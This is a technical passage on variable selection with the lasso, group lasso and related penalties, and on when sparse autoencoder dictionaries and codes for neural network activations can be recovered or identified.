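The irrepresentable condition is a limitation of the penalty, since the data in the three-variable example are enough to identify the correct variables. Ordinary least squares has no penalty, so irrelevant variables don't have to compensate for shrinkage. When the covariance matrix is invertible, the least squares estimates converge to the true coefficients with errors of order $1/\sqrt n$. Discarding every group whose coefficient vector is shorter than a threshold then selects the correct groups in the limit, whatever the correlations, provided the threshold goes to zero more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$.

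With 1,000 observations and noise of variance 1, least squares would estimate the coefficients of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ as roughly 1, 1 and 0, with standard errors of about 0.05, 0.05 and 0.06. A threshold of 0.5 would almost certainly keep the true pair and drop $X_3$, which the lasso cannot do reliably at any sample size. Correlation still inflates the standard errors, but more data shrinks them.

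The lasso remains useful because thresholding needs a good first estimate. Zhao and Yu found that with large samples the lasso selected variables no better than thresholding, even when the irrepresentable condition held, but that it seemed to have an advantage with small samples. When there are more variables than observations, least squares has no unique solution to threshold. A dictionary with more atoms than dimensions has the same problem, since many combinations of its atoms give the same activation. Another option is to reduce the penalty on groups that appear important in a preliminary fit. *Fast high-dimensional mean testing via logistic regression* (2026) notes that such adaptive weights can remove the need for the irrepresentable condition, though the second stage requires more computation.

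## Wrong groups, many groups and reweighted penalties

Bach's theorems assume that the groups are given and that their number stays fixed as the sample size grows. In practice, an analyst often has to guess the groups and may have more groups than observations. Whether grouping then helps depends on how closely the guessed groups match the coefficients that are truly nonzero.

### What correct groups save

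Huang and Zhang (2009), in *The Benefit of Group Sparsity*, compared upper bounds on the squared error of the estimated coefficients. Suppose that $p$ variables fall into $m$ groups, that $s$ of the true coefficients are nonzero, and that the $g$ groups containing them hold $k$ variables in total. Leaving out constants, the noise variance and a division by the sample size, the bounds are

$$\text{lasso: } s\log p,\qquad\qquad \text{group lasso: } k+g\log m .$$

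If the nonzero coefficients fill their groups, $k=s$ and the second term becomes $s+g\log m$.

The logarithms appear because the penalty must be large enough to keep out noise. Among $p$ irrelevant variables, the largest chance covariance with the noise grows like $\sqrt{\log p}$, so $\lambda$ must be at least that large. The lasso then shrinks every selected coefficient by about $\lambda$, which adds roughly $\log p$ to the squared error for each one. In a group of $d$ variables, the noise has a length of about $\sqrt d$, and the extra margin needed to cover the noisiest of $m$ groups grows like $\sqrt{\log m}$, whatever the group size. Each active group therefore adds about $d+\log m$ to the squared error, with the logarithm counted once per group instead of once per coefficient.

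With 1,000 variables in 100 groups of ten and 80 nonzero coefficients, the lasso term is about 553. If the 80 coefficients fill eight groups, the group lasso term is about 117. If each is in a different group, $k$ is 800 and the group lasso term rises to about 1,168. The two terms are equal at about 38 active groups, or roughly two nonzero coefficients per group.

These leading terms omit constants, so they show rates of growth but cannot establish which method is better in a close case. Huang and Zhang's simulations include an example, with 512 variables, 64 coefficients of $\pm1$ and 192 observations. They measured the length of the coefficient error relative to the length of the true vector. With groups of four that the nonzero coefficients filled exactly, the group lasso had an error of 0.04 in one run and the lasso 0.34. With groups of 16 that were on average only a quarter full, the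 group lasso had an error of 0.67 and the lasso 0.36. Averages over 100 runs gave the same ranking in both cases. Yet the leading terms in the second case are about 311 for the group lasso and 399 for the lasso, which favours the group lasso. A likely reason for the mismatch is that the 16 active groups held 256 variables, more than the number of observations, so even knowing the correct groups would not have determined the coefficients.

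Groups of uneven size cause a separate problem. Huang and Zhang ran a version of their experiment with 32 large groups and 32 groups of one variable each. The group lasso did better than the lasso when the active groups were large, and worse when all four active groups were single variables. They conclude that the group lasso favours large groups, and they doubt that adjusting the penalty weights would fix this.

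A comparison of two upper bounds cannot prove that one method beats another, because the lasso might do better than its bound. Lounici, Pontil and colleagues (2010), in *Oracle Inequalities and Optimal Inference under Group Sparsity*, closed this gap with a lower bound on the lasso's error. They studied $T$ regressions, called tasks, in which the same $s$ out of $M$ variables matter. Each variable's coefficients across the tasks form one group. With uncorrelated variables and large enough coefficients, the lasso's average prediction error is at least of order $s\log(MT)/n$, where $n$ is the number of observations per task. The group lasso's is at most of order

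$$\frac{s}{n}\Big(1+\frac{\log M}{T}\Big).$$

Once there are more than about $\log M$ tasks (about 14 for a million variables), the number of candidate variables hardly matters. But this result concerns growth rates. With the proven constants and the lightest lasso penalty that the theorem covers, the lasso's lower bound exceeds the group lasso's upper bound only when $\log(MT)$ is above 64, which would take more than $10^{27}$ coefficients. The simulations are better evidence that the group lasso's advantage appears at ordinary sizes.

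### When tasks share only some variables

Negahban and Wainwright (2009), in *Simultaneous support recovery in high dimensions*, worked out exactly how much the tasks must agree for a related penalty to help. The penalty takes each variable's largest absolute coefficient across tasks and sums these over the variables. If a variable has a coefficient of 2 in the first task, any coefficient between -2 and 2 in the second adds nothing to the penalty. This helps if the variable matters in both tasks and hurts if it matters in only one.

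They considered two tasks with $s$ active variables each, a fraction $\alpha$ of which are common to both. For independent standard Gaussian variables, and shared coefficients of almost equal size in the two tasks, the number of observations at which recovery of the supports and signs switches from failure to success is about

$$(4-3\alpha)\,s\log p ,$$

when $s$ is small compared with $p$. Two separate lassos need about $2s\log p$. The block penalty therefore needs fewer observations only if the overlap is above two thirds. With complete overlap it needs half as many as the lasso, with half the variables in common it needs 25% more, and with none in common it needs twice as many. Simulations with 128 to 512 variables matched these thresholds closely.

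The sizes of the coefficients matter too. If the shared coefficients differ between the tasks by more than $\lambda$, the factor $4-3\alpha$ becomes at least $4-2\alpha$, which is above 2 unless the overlap is complete. So two tasks can depend on nearly the same variables and still gain nothing from the block penalty. These thresholds are for a block penalty that uses the maximum, not the Euclidean length used in the group lasso. Negahban and Wainwright cite concurrent work in which the Euclidean version reduces the number of observations needed by up to a factor equal to the number of tasks.

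### Groups that overlap

A gene can belong to several pathways, so natural groups often overlap. Two extensions of the group lasso handle overlapping groups, and they select different sets of variables.

In *Structured Variable Selection with Sparsity-Inducing Norms*, Jenatton, Audibert and Bach (2009) keep the penalty as a sum of the groups' Euclidean lengths but let a variable belong to more than one group. The penalty still sets whole groups to zero, so the zero coefficients form a union of groups and the selected variables are the rest. The paper proves that this holds with probability one for sufficiently sparse solutions when the outcome has a continuous distribution.

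Jacob and colleagues proposed the other extension, also in 2009. Bach and colleagues explain that it amounts to giving each variable a separate copy in each of its groups, applying the ordinary group lasso to the copies, and adding up their coefficients. A variable is selected if any of its groups is, so the selected variables form a union of groups. *Group Lasso with Overlaps* calls this the latent group lasso, but "latent" here does not refer to the latents of an SAE.

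Three variables with the groups $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,3\}$ show the difference:

| Penalty | Possible sets of zeros | Possible selections |
|---|---|---|
| Jenatton and colleagues | none, $\{1,2\}$, $\{2,3\}$, all | all, $\{3\}$, $\{1\}$, none |
| Jacob and colleagues | none, $\{3\}$, $\{1\}$, all | all, $\{1,2\}$, $\{2,3\}$, none |

If the groups are pathways and only the first pathway matters, the first penalty cannot select the right genes, because removing the second pathway also removes gene 2, which belongs to both. The second penalty can select exactly genes 1 and 2. Neither penalty can select gene 2 alone. The first penalty also counts gene 2 in both lengths and each of the other genes in only one. Bach and colleagues warn that the choice of group weights matters much more when groups overlap.

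The first penalty is useful when the analyst knows what shape the answer should have. For variables in a line, such as positions along a chromosome, the groups can be all the runs that start at the left end and all the runs that stop at the right end. Removing one run from each end leaves an unbroken interval. On a grid of pixels, similar groups built from rows and columns leave a rectangle. Some families of shapes are impossible, because a penalty that allows two patterns also allows their intersection. For example, a penalty that allows the neighbouring pairs $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,3\}$ must also allow variable 2 alone.

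If the true pattern isn't an allowed one, this penalty can at best recover the smallest allowed pattern that contains it, which Jenatton and colleagues call the hull. They show that the method estimates the hull consistently under certain conditions. If only variables 2 and 9 matter in a line of ten, the hull is the interval from 2 to 9, so even the best possible result includes six irrelevant variables. On a ten-by-ten grid with two active pixels in opposite corners, the hull is the entire grid. Because the groups allow only intervals or rectangles, finding one in the output is not evidence that the true pattern has that shape.

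The sparse group lasso handles groups that are only partly active. It adds the lasso penalty to the group penalty, which is equivalent to also treating each variable as its own group. For an uncorrelated pair with least-squares estimate $(0.1,\,0.9)$ and a strength of 0.2 for each penalty, the lasso part first gives $(0,\,0.7)$ and the group part then shrinks this to $(0,\,0.5)$. The group penalty alone would keep both coefficients nonzero. The analyst has to choose two penalty strengths instead of one.

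### Why the selected set is usually too large

The lasso failed in the previous section's three-variable example because the variables were correlated. But choosing the penalty that gives the best predictions leads to selecting too many groups even without correlation, as a simple case shows.

Suppose there are 100 uncorrelated groups of two variables with equal weights. Ten groups are active and have large coefficients, and each least-squares coefficient has noise with standard deviation 1. The group lasso shortens each active group's vector by $\lambda$, so together the active groups contribute about $10(2+\lambda^2)$ to the expected squared error. An inactive group stays in the model if its noise vector is longer than $\lambda$, which happens with probability $e^{-\lambda^2/2}$. The total expected error, including that from the 90 inactive groups, is lowest at $\lambda\approx1.5$. At that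 penalty, about 29 inactive groups stay in the model. Reducing the expected number of false groups to one requires raising $\lambda$ to 3, which roughly doubles the error because it shrinks the ten active groups more.

General guarantees on the number of selected groups are loose. Lounici and colleagues prove that, when all groups have equal penalties, the group lasso selects at most a fixed multiple of the true number of groups, but that multiple is at least 64.

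False variables can also enter the model before true ones. In *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* (2017), Su, Bogdan and Candès considered independent Gaussian variables of which a fixed fraction, however small, is active. They proved that true and false variables mix along the lasso's path, no matter how strong the true effects are. Shrinkage leaves part of each active variable's effect in the residual. When many variables are active, these parts together act like extra noise, which stronger effects do not remove. Even a heavy penalty may therefore leave false variables in the model.

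### Thresholds and adaptive weights

One remedy is to fit the group lasso and then discard the groups with short coefficient vectors. Lounici and colleagues prove that this selects exactly the correct groups with high probability if every active group's true coefficient vector is longer than twice the cutoff and all correlations between variables are tiny. With eight active groups and ten standardised variables in every group, the correlation between variables in matching positions of different groups must be below 0.009, and most other correlations below 0.0009. The cutoff also depends on the noise level, which the analyst has to know or estimate. Few real datasets would meet these conditions, though they may be far from necessary.

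Adaptive weights use the first fit differently. The second fit gives group $j$ the penalty weight $a_j=1/\|\tilde\beta_j\|_2$, where $\tilde\beta_j$ is the group's preliminary estimate, so groups with small estimates are penalised more heavily and groups with large estimates shrink less. In Bach's version of the irrepresentable condition, the value is divided by the weight of the inactive group and multiplied by the weights of the active groups, so good preliminary estimates push it towards zero.

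The earlier three-variable example shows how good the preliminary fit must be. Weights based on the lasso fit at $\lambda=0.1$, where the irrelevant $X_3$ had a coefficient of only about 0.07, reduce the value from 1.2 to 0.10, and a second fit with a suitable penalty selects the correct pair. But at $\lambda=1$ the first fit contains $X_3$ alone, so the two true variables get infinite weights and the second fit cannot select them. The preliminary fit may include irrelevant groups as long as their coefficients are small, but it must not miss a relevant one, which requires every relevant group to have an effect large enough to detect.

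### Penalties that stop shrinking

Huang and colleagues review penalties that level off, so that large coefficients escape shrinkage. In the group version of the minimax concave penalty, or MCP, an uncorrelated group with least-squares estimate $z$ becomes

$$\hat\theta=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\gamma}{\gamma-1}\Big(1-\dfrac{\lambda}{\|z\|_2}\Big)_+z & \text{if }\|z\|_2\le\gamma\lambda,\\[2mm] z & \text{if }\|z\|_2>\gamma\lambda.\end{cases}$$

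Here $\gamma>1$ sets how soon the shrinkage stops. As $\gamma$ grows, the rule approaches the group lasso, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1, the rule either keeps each group unchanged or drops it. For single variables, Huang and colleagues report a suggested value of about 2.7. With that value and $\lambda=0.3$, the rule leaves the group estimate $(0.6,\,0.8)$ unchanged, while the group lasso would shorten it by 30%.

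Without shrinkage, nothing remains in the residual for an irrelevant variable to explain. In the three-variable example with the same settings, the true coefficients $(1,1,0)$ are a local minimum of the population problem, because the residual is then pure noise. But the penalty is not convex, and the problem has a second local minimum at $(0,0,1.2)$, which uses only the irrelevant variable. Excluding the noise, error plus penalty is 0.24 at the correct solution and 0.40 at the wrong one. An algorithm that starts with a heavy penalty and lowers it in small steps, beginning each fit from the last, will still be at the wrong solution when $\lambda$ reaches 0.3. The method thus needs relevant groups with vectors longer than $\gamma\lambda$, a reasonable choice of $\gamma$, and a starting point that leads the algorithm to the right minimum.

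### Changing the variables instead of the penalty

Sometimes many variables are correlated because they all depend on a few common causes, as share prices depend on the whole market. Suppose each standardised variable is $X_j=b_jf+u_j$, where $f$ is a shared factor with variance 1 and the remainders $u_j$ are uncorrelated. Let ten active variables have $b_j=0.5$ and positive coefficients, and an irrelevant one have $b_j=0.9$. The irrelevant variable's irrepresentable total is $10\times0.45/(1+9\times0.25)$, or about 1.38, so the lasso fails. If the analyst replaces each $X_j$ with $u_j$ and adds $f$ to the regression without a penalty, the ten variables keep the same coefficients and the total falls to zero.

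The analyst has to decide how many factors there are and estimate $f$ from the data, which works well only when many variables depend on $f$. The remaining parts must also be nearly uncorrelated. The original three-variable example lacks this structure, because a single factor linking $X_3$ to both $X_1$ and $X_2$ would correlate $X_1$ with $X_2$, which are uncorrelated in the example.

When variables are nearly copies of one another, an analyst may settle for finding the right cluster. Gauraha and Parui (2016) propose a three-stage method in *Efficient Clustering of Correlated Variables and Variable Selection in High-Dimensional Linear Models*. The first stage runs the lasso and adds back any variable strongly correlated with a selected one. The second clusters the resulting variables by their correlations. The third applies either the lasso to the average of each cluster or the group lasso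 to whole clusters. Running the lasso first leaves fewer variables to cluster, which saves much of the computing time.

Averaging the variables in a cluster works when their coefficients have the same sign. If two standardised variables have coefficients of 1 and $-1$, their average is uncorrelated with their combined effect, so the lasso applied to the averages will miss the cluster however strong the effect is. The group lasso does not have this problem.

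Gauraha and Parui prove that the group version selects the correct clusters if the clustering finds the true groups and each group is either entirely active or entirely inactive. They also assume the group irrepresentable condition and at least one sufficiently large coefficient in every active group. The assumption that groups are entirely active or inactive can easily fail, because highly correlated variables need not be equally relevant. In the three-variable example, a rule that joined variables with correlations of 0.6 would put all three in one cluster. The group lasso would then keep or drop them together and could not separate $X_3$ from the two variables that matter.

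## When a learned dictionary is determined by the data

Finding which atoms of a known dictionary are active in an activation is a regression problem. Most dictionaries for neural networks are overcomplete, meaning they have more atoms than dimensions. Many codes (lists of coefficients on the atoms) therefore rebuild the activation exactly, and only sparsity can single one out.

### Reading a known dictionary

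A dictionary's spark is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. If the spark is above $2k$, an activation has at most one code with $k$ or fewer active atoms. Suppose two different codes of this kind gave the same activation. Their difference would have at most $2k$ nonzero entries, and the dictionary would map it to zero. Some set of $2k$ or fewer atoms would then be linearly dependent, which contradicts the spark being above $2k$.

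The pentagon in Elhage and colleagues' toy network has a spark of only 3, because its five directions lie in a plane, where any three are linearly dependent. Only codes with one active atom are therefore guaranteed to be unique. If two non-neighbouring features are both active at strength 1, their directions add up to 0.62 times the direction of the feature between them. This is the same activation that the middle feature would produce if it were active alone at strength 0.62, so the two cases cannot be distinguished from the activation.

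In higher dimensions, codes with more active atoms can be unique. Any $d+1$ atoms in $d$ dimensions are dependent, so the spark is at most $d+1$, and randomly drawn directions reach this maximum with probability 1. With 16,384 random atoms in 2,304 dimensions, codes with up to 1,152 active atoms are therefore unique. But this holds only for exact reconstruction. If some atoms are nearly dependent, a tiny error in the activation can change the code completely.

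The restricted isometry property covers such errors. A dictionary $D$ has it at level $\delta$ if every code $z$ with at most $2k$ active atoms satisfies

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|_2^2\ \le\ \|Dz\|_2^2\ \le\ (1+\delta)\|z\|_2^2 .$$

If $\delta<1$ and two codes with $k$ active atoms give activations a distance $\eta$ apart, the codes differ by at most $\eta/\sqrt{1-\delta}$. Random directions satisfy this condition with high probability if there are enough dimensions, and for a fixed $k$ the number required grows only with the logarithm of the number of atoms. Checking the inequality for a particular large dictionary is intractable because it covers every combination of atoms, and computing the spark is also intractable.

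Coherence, the largest absolute cosine similarity $\mu$ between two atoms, requires only pairwise comparisons. For atoms of length 1, cosine similarity plays the part of correlation, so Zhao and Yu's bound for the lasso carries over. A regression of an inactive atom on $k$ active ones gives coefficients whose absolute values sum to at most $k\mu/(1-(k-1)\mu)$. This is below 1 when

$$k<\tfrac12\Big(1+\frac1\mu\Big).$$

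The same inequality implies that the spark exceeds $2k$, which makes the sparse code unique. It also ensures that, without noise, the lasso selects the code's atoms when the penalty is small enough. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) gives a looser condition, $(k-1)\mu<1$, but it guarantees only that any $k$ atoms are linearly independent. The pentagon, with a coherence of 0.81, meets this condition for $k=2$, but its codes with two active atoms are not unique.

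An overcomplete dictionary cannot have arbitrarily low coherence. According to the simplest of the Welch bounds, which *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) sets out, the average squared inner product over all pairs of $n$ atoms in $d$ dimensions, including each atom with itself, is at least $1/d$. Taking out the self-pairs gives

$$\mu\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}} .$$

For 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, the coherence is at least 0.019, so the guarantee covers at most 26 active atoms. Randomly drawn atoms would have a coherence of about 0.12, which lowers the limit to four.

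Many SAEs have more active latents than this, but staying within the limit is sufficient for recovery, not necessary. The limit covers even the worst choice of active atoms, and most choices are much better. By a normal approximation, 100 atoms picked at random from a random dictionary of this size meet the irrepresentable condition about 96% of the time.

Overcomplete dictionaries can satisfy that condition for some active sets, but every one of them violates it for others. Bach's theorems assume an invertible covariance matrix, which no overcomplete dictionary has, but the condition itself inverts only the part of the matrix that belongs to the active atoms. With a single active atom, the total for any inactive atom is their absolute cosine similarity, which is below 1 unless the two lie on the same line. If there are as many independent active atoms as dimensions, each inactive atom is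 an exact linear combination of them. Since all atoms have length 1, the absolute coefficients must sum to at least 1, and the condition fails for some pattern of signs.

An SAE has the further problem that its encoder does not solve a lasso, so it can select the wrong atoms. Suppose two perpendicular atoms are active at strength 1, and a third, inactive atom has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with each. An encoder that takes each atom's inner product with the activation gets 1, 1 and 1.2. TopK with $K=2$ would keep the inactive atom and drop one of the active ones.

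Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that recovery in a single pass is guaranteed only when coherence is low. They built an SAE that uses matching pursuit, which picks the best-fitting atom, subtracts its contribution and repeats. On images of handwritten digits, it learned a more coherent dictionary than four one-pass SAEs, although the atoms it chose for any one image were less coherent. Low coherence in a trained dictionary may therefore come from the encoder rather than the data. Matching pursuit can also make mistakes, and in the three-atom example it too would start with the inactive atom.

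### Why a learned dictionary merges features

When the dictionary is also learned, the L1 penalty affects the atoms as well as the codes. If two perpendicular unit features $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both active at strength 1, as in Till's example, using separate atoms gives an L1 penalty of 2, while using the merged atom $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt2$ gives a penalty of only 1.41.

This follows from the triangle inequality. If atoms of length 1 with nonnegative coefficients add up to $x$, the coefficients sum to at least $\|x\|_2$, with equality only if every active atom points along $x$. The cheapest perfect reconstruction of any activation is therefore an atom of its own. Which atoms an SAE with limited width will merge depends on how the features occur:

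| How the features occur | Atoms that match them | Atoms with a lower L1 cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ and $f_2$ only together | $f_1,\ f_2$ | $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt2$ | merging |
| each alone, and both together | $f_1,\ f_2$ | $f_1,\ f_2,\ (f_1+f_2)/\sqrt2$ | composition |
| $f_1$ alone, $f_2$ only with $f_1$ | $f_1,\ f_2$ | $f_1,\ (f_1+f_2)/\sqrt2$ | absorption |

In each row, both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly, and the second lowers the cost of the joint activation from 2 to 1.41.

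In the first row, the activations contain no information that could separate the features. Varying the features' strengths does not necessarily solve this. Suppose the strengths vary independently between 0.5 and 1, but both features are always present. One atom is no longer enough, but the atoms $(2,1)/\sqrt5$ and $(1,2)/\sqrt5$, written in terms of $f_1$ and $f_2$, can reconstruct every activation with nonnegative coefficients. Their L1 penalty is always about 25% lower than that of the true pair. The SAE would reconstruct the activations perfectly with two latents, but both latents would have the wrong direction. For the SAE to learn the true directions, the data must include inputs where each feature appears without the other.

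A wider dictionary makes it easier for an SAE to lower its sparsity penalty through composition, the case that Till described. Suppose every input shows one of ten colours and one of ten shapes, and these features have perpendicular directions and unit strength. Twenty atoms can represent them, with two active on each input. With 100 atoms, an SAE can assign one to each coloured shape, which halves L0 and lowers the L1 penalty from 2 to 1.41 but leaves no latent that responds to red things in general.

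Absorption needs no extra width. Let $f_1$ be "starts with S" and $f_2$ the word "short", which never occurs without $f_1$. The second atom can take over any share $t$ of the general feature:

$$f_1+f_2=(1-t)\,f_1+(f_2+t f_1).$$

The L1 penalty is $(1-t)+\sqrt{1+t^2}$, which falls steadily from 2 at $t=0$ to 1.41 at $t=1$, so even a small step towards absorption reduces it. At $t=1$ the general latent does not activate on the word "short", a pattern researchers have also measured in trained SAEs.

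### What an optimal dictionary can contain

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, generalises these calculations without assuming that the data come from a true dictionary. Dorrell leaves out the encoder and studies a loss of squared error plus an L1 penalty, with nonnegative codes. At a local minimum, where no small change lowers the loss, the angles between the atoms must be related to the ranges of the latents.

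Take two latents $d$ and $j$ with an angle $\theta_{dj}$ between their atoms, and let $u_j$ be the activity of latent $j$ divided by its mean over all inputs. At a local minimum,

$$\min_{z_d=0}u_j\ \le\ 1-\cos\theta_{dj}\ \le\ \max_{z_d=0}u_j ,$$

where the minimum and maximum run over the inputs on which latent $d$ is off. The full condition treats all latents at once. For each latent $d$, the list of values $1-\cos\theta_{dj}$ must be a weighted average of the lists of activities $u_j$ on the inputs where $d$ is off.

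The upper limit extends the absorption calculation to atoms at any angle. If latent $j$ fires only when latent $d$ does, the SAE can add a little of atom $d$ to atom $j$ and reduce latent $d$ to match. The L1 penalty then changes at the rate $-(1-\cos\theta_{dj})$ per unit of latent $j$'s activity, so the penalty falls unless the two atoms are identical.

Independent sparse features easily meet the condition. If each is active on 10% of inputs at a fixed strength, $u_j$ ranges from 0 to 10 while the other feature is off, and $1-\cos\theta_{dj}$ is never above 2, so every angle is allowed. Correlated features can also meet the condition if each sometimes fires strongly while the other is off. Mutually exclusive categories such as "mammal" and "fish" meet it if their atoms are perpendicular. If no category is present on at least half of the inputs, they meet it at any angle.

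Strict hierarchies fail the condition unless the two atoms coincide, because "labrador" is off whenever "dog" is off, which makes both limits zero. Splitting "dog" into separate breeds removes the hierarchy by making the latents mutually exclusive. Absorption also does this, by turning the general latent into "dogs that are not labradors". The lack of a general latent in an SAE is therefore poor evidence that the network has no general feature, since the loss would remove the latent even if the network had the feature.

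The atom for a general feature can still be distorted when the dictionary omits the more specific feature. Dorrell derives a similar condition for the reconstruction error, which implies that a "dog" atom must include part of a missing "labrador" direction even if the two are perpendicular. As a simple case of hedging, suppose a fifth of dog inputs show labradors, both features have strength 1, and only one latent is available. If we ignore the penalty and the offset, the atom with the lowest squared error tilts about 13 degrees from "dog" towards "labrador".

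Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on an SAE trained on one layer of the language model GPT-2 small. Among the 3,700 latents that fired often enough to test, no pair violated the condition on text like the training data. When the same SAE was applied to activations from an earlier layer, 146 pairs violated it, and others did so on French, German and computer code. In Python code, for example, a latent for islands and beaches fired only when a latent for stray spaces also fired, although the two never fired together in ordinary prose.

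Passing the test shows only that training came close to what the loss rewards. The test is also weak, because a single token on which the specific latent fires without the general one can be enough to pass it. Violations are more useful in practice, as a warning that an SAE's dictionary does not fit the data it is applied to.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Two independent features with perpendicular atoms satisfy it, but a third latent for their combination (composition) can still lower the loss. If the penalty is $2\lambda$ times the sum of the coefficients and the offset is fixed at zero, the SAE shrinks each active coefficient by $\lambda$. When both features are active, the error vector is therefore $r=\lambda f_1+\lambda f_2$, which has length $1.41\lambda$. Adding a new atom $v$ at a small strength $\varepsilon$ lowers the squared error by about $2\varepsilon\,v\cdot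 r$ and raises the penalty by $2\lambda\varepsilon$. The best $v$ points along $r$ and lowers the loss whenever $r$ is longer than $\lambda$, as it is here.

Dorrell proves that if a dictionary is locally optimal and no input has an error longer than $\lambda$, no wider dictionary can have a lower loss. Until both conditions hold, widening the SAE keeps splitting its latents. In the limit, each ray of data starting from the offset gets its own atom, and inputs within $\lambda$ of the offset activate no latents. In an experiment with points arranged in a two-dimensional cross, a dictionary with 30 latents used only four, one for each arm. Real activations rarely share a ray, so the limit approaches one latent per input. No practical SAE is nearly that wide, but the result shows that the L1 loss alone does not make splitting stop at the network's own features. *Feature Superposition in Neural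 Networks* (2026) likewise argues that widening a dictionary supplies candidate directions without establishing that the model uses them.

### Stable dictionaries with unstable codes

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent fits on unlimited data give almost the same dictionary and almost the same codes, apart from the order and signs of the atoms. They prove that fits can agree this closely on the dictionary and still disagree on the codes.

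The proof uses a plane with four atoms, such as $f_1$, $f_2$, $(2,1)/\sqrt5$ and $(1,2)/\sqrt5$. The activation $f_1+f_2$ is the sum of the first two atoms at strength 1, and also the sum of the other two at strength 0.745. Both codes reconstruct it perfectly with two active atoms, and TopK limits only the number of active latents, so their loss is the same. Two SAEs could therefore share this dictionary and still disagree about which latents are active. The full construction is artificial because it puts every atom in a space whose dimension equals the number of active latents. The theorem shows that a stable dictionary is not enough to determine which latents are active, but it does not show that training produces dictionaries like this one.

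Restricted isometry would rule out such cases, but nobody can check it for every combination of thousands of atoms. Nelson and colleagues check an approximate version, which applies the inequality only to the union of the active sets of any two observed inputs. They prove that if two SAEs satisfy this version and have a small reconstruction error on every input, their dictionaries and codes nearly agree, and the differences vanish as the error goes to zero.

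The theorem also requires enough variety in the data. No two latents may always fire together, and the strengths within each active set must spread over a region with positive volume. When Nelson and colleagues translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, they found that the original assumption about the strengths was too weak and strengthened it. They also stress that the theorem concerns agreement between fits and does not establish that either recovers a true dictionary.

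Their identifiable SAE, or iSAE, changes the standard TopK model in up to three ways. AbsTopK keeps the largest coefficients of either sign, so the dictionary no longer needs separate atoms for opposite directions. An added penalty pushes the atoms towards the approximate isometry condition. The iSAE-ME version also replaces the single-pass encoder with a five-step one. Nelson and colleagues trained each model from several random starting points, with 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions and 40 active latents. The table gives the average cosine similarity of matched atoms, followed by the overlap of the active sets (the number of latents active in both fits divided by the number active in either).

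| Model | Synthetic data with random atoms | Pythia-160M (language) | DINOv2 (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61, 0.11 | 0.81, 0.40 | 0.84, 0.52 |
| AbsTopK | 0.94, 0.49 | 0.87, 0.63 | 0.86, 0.52 |
| iSAE | 0.93, 0.49 | 0.86, 0.53 | 0.85, 0.59 |
| iSAE-ME | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.80, 0.38 | 0.81, 0.36 |

On the synthetic data, the full model is almost perfectly stable. Random atoms at this size have a coherence of about 0.19, so the coherence guarantee covers only two or three active atoms, far fewer than the 40 here. Overlap also depends heavily on the encoder. The AbsTopK dictionaries nearly agreed, but their own encoders produced an overlap of only 0.49. When Nelson and colleagues used orthogonal matching pursuit instead, the overlap rose to 0.91.

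These gains only partly carry over to real networks. On both real models, iSAE-ME had the lowest reconstruction error but was less stable than plain TopK. The version without the extra encoder steps was more stable than TopK but reconstructed slightly worse. On Pythia, AbsTopK without the isometry penalty was the most stable. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation is the main remaining obstacle, though the dictionaries may also be too small. A third possibility is that real activations, unlike the synthetic data, are not sparse sums of fixed directions.

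### What the recovery theorems assume

Several theorems from 2025 and 2026 each show that a particular method recovers the true features. All of them assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed feature directions, but their other assumptions differ.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a sparse autoencoder recovers the true features when they are independent and so rare that two are almost never active at once. The proof assumes that the encoder has no offset and reuses the decoder's weights, and that no two feature directions have a positive inner product. Dorrell notes that at most $2d$ directions in $d$ dimensions can meet this last condition, so a space of 2,304 dimensions allows at most 4,608.

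Cui and colleagues also show how recovery fails when features are less rare. In their example, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two point in opposite directions. The SAE recovers 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The failure is due more to the representation than to the SAE, because the activation contains only the difference between the two opposing features.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, allow each input to contain several features, as long as that number stays fixed while the total number of features $n$ grows. They require the features' directions to be nearly perpendicular. They also require that, among the inputs that contain one feature, the share that contains any other given feature is far below $1/\sqrt n$. Any other dictionary that meets the same assumptions then either approximately matches the true one or splits some of its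 features.

For 16,384 features, the co-occurrence threshold $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.8%. A feature present on 1% of inputs exceeds it even if it is independent of all the others. Related features can co-occur much more often. For example, "dog" is present on every input that contains "labrador". In simulations with 256 features, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached $1/\sqrt n$.

Chen and colleagues also prove that a training algorithm finds the features, whereas most recovery theorems do not cover training. The proof assumes random Gaussian feature directions, an encoder that shares the decoder's weights, a fixed negative offset and a very wide SAE. For 384 features, with three active at equal strength and each latent firing on 1% of inputs, the required width is roughly 384 million latents. Their simulations needed at most three latents per feature. The theory treats latents as learning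 independently, but in practice a latent that has found a feature removes it from the error that trains the others.

Wang and colleagues study an SAE whose latents have a fixed order, trained so that the first few latents reconstruct the input as well as possible on their own. They state that this SAE recovers the true atoms, in order of frequency, if each input has at most $m$ active features and the dictionary's spark is above $2m$. But the spark condition makes codes unique only for a given dictionary. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ always occur together at strength 1, a merged atom reconstructs every activation with one latent and gives a lower ordered loss than the true pair. The theorem therefore also requires sufficiently varied data.

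Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, allow dictionaries too small to hold every feature. They assume that exactly $K$ features are active on each input, that their strengths vary over the whole range from 0 to 1, and that for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other. Under these assumptions, any dictionary whose loss is within a constant factor of the lowest possible recovers every feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the total frequency of the features that do not fit. A second theorem extends this result to families of features in which a parent is active whenever one of its children is.

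| Work | Features active at once | Co-occurrence | Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
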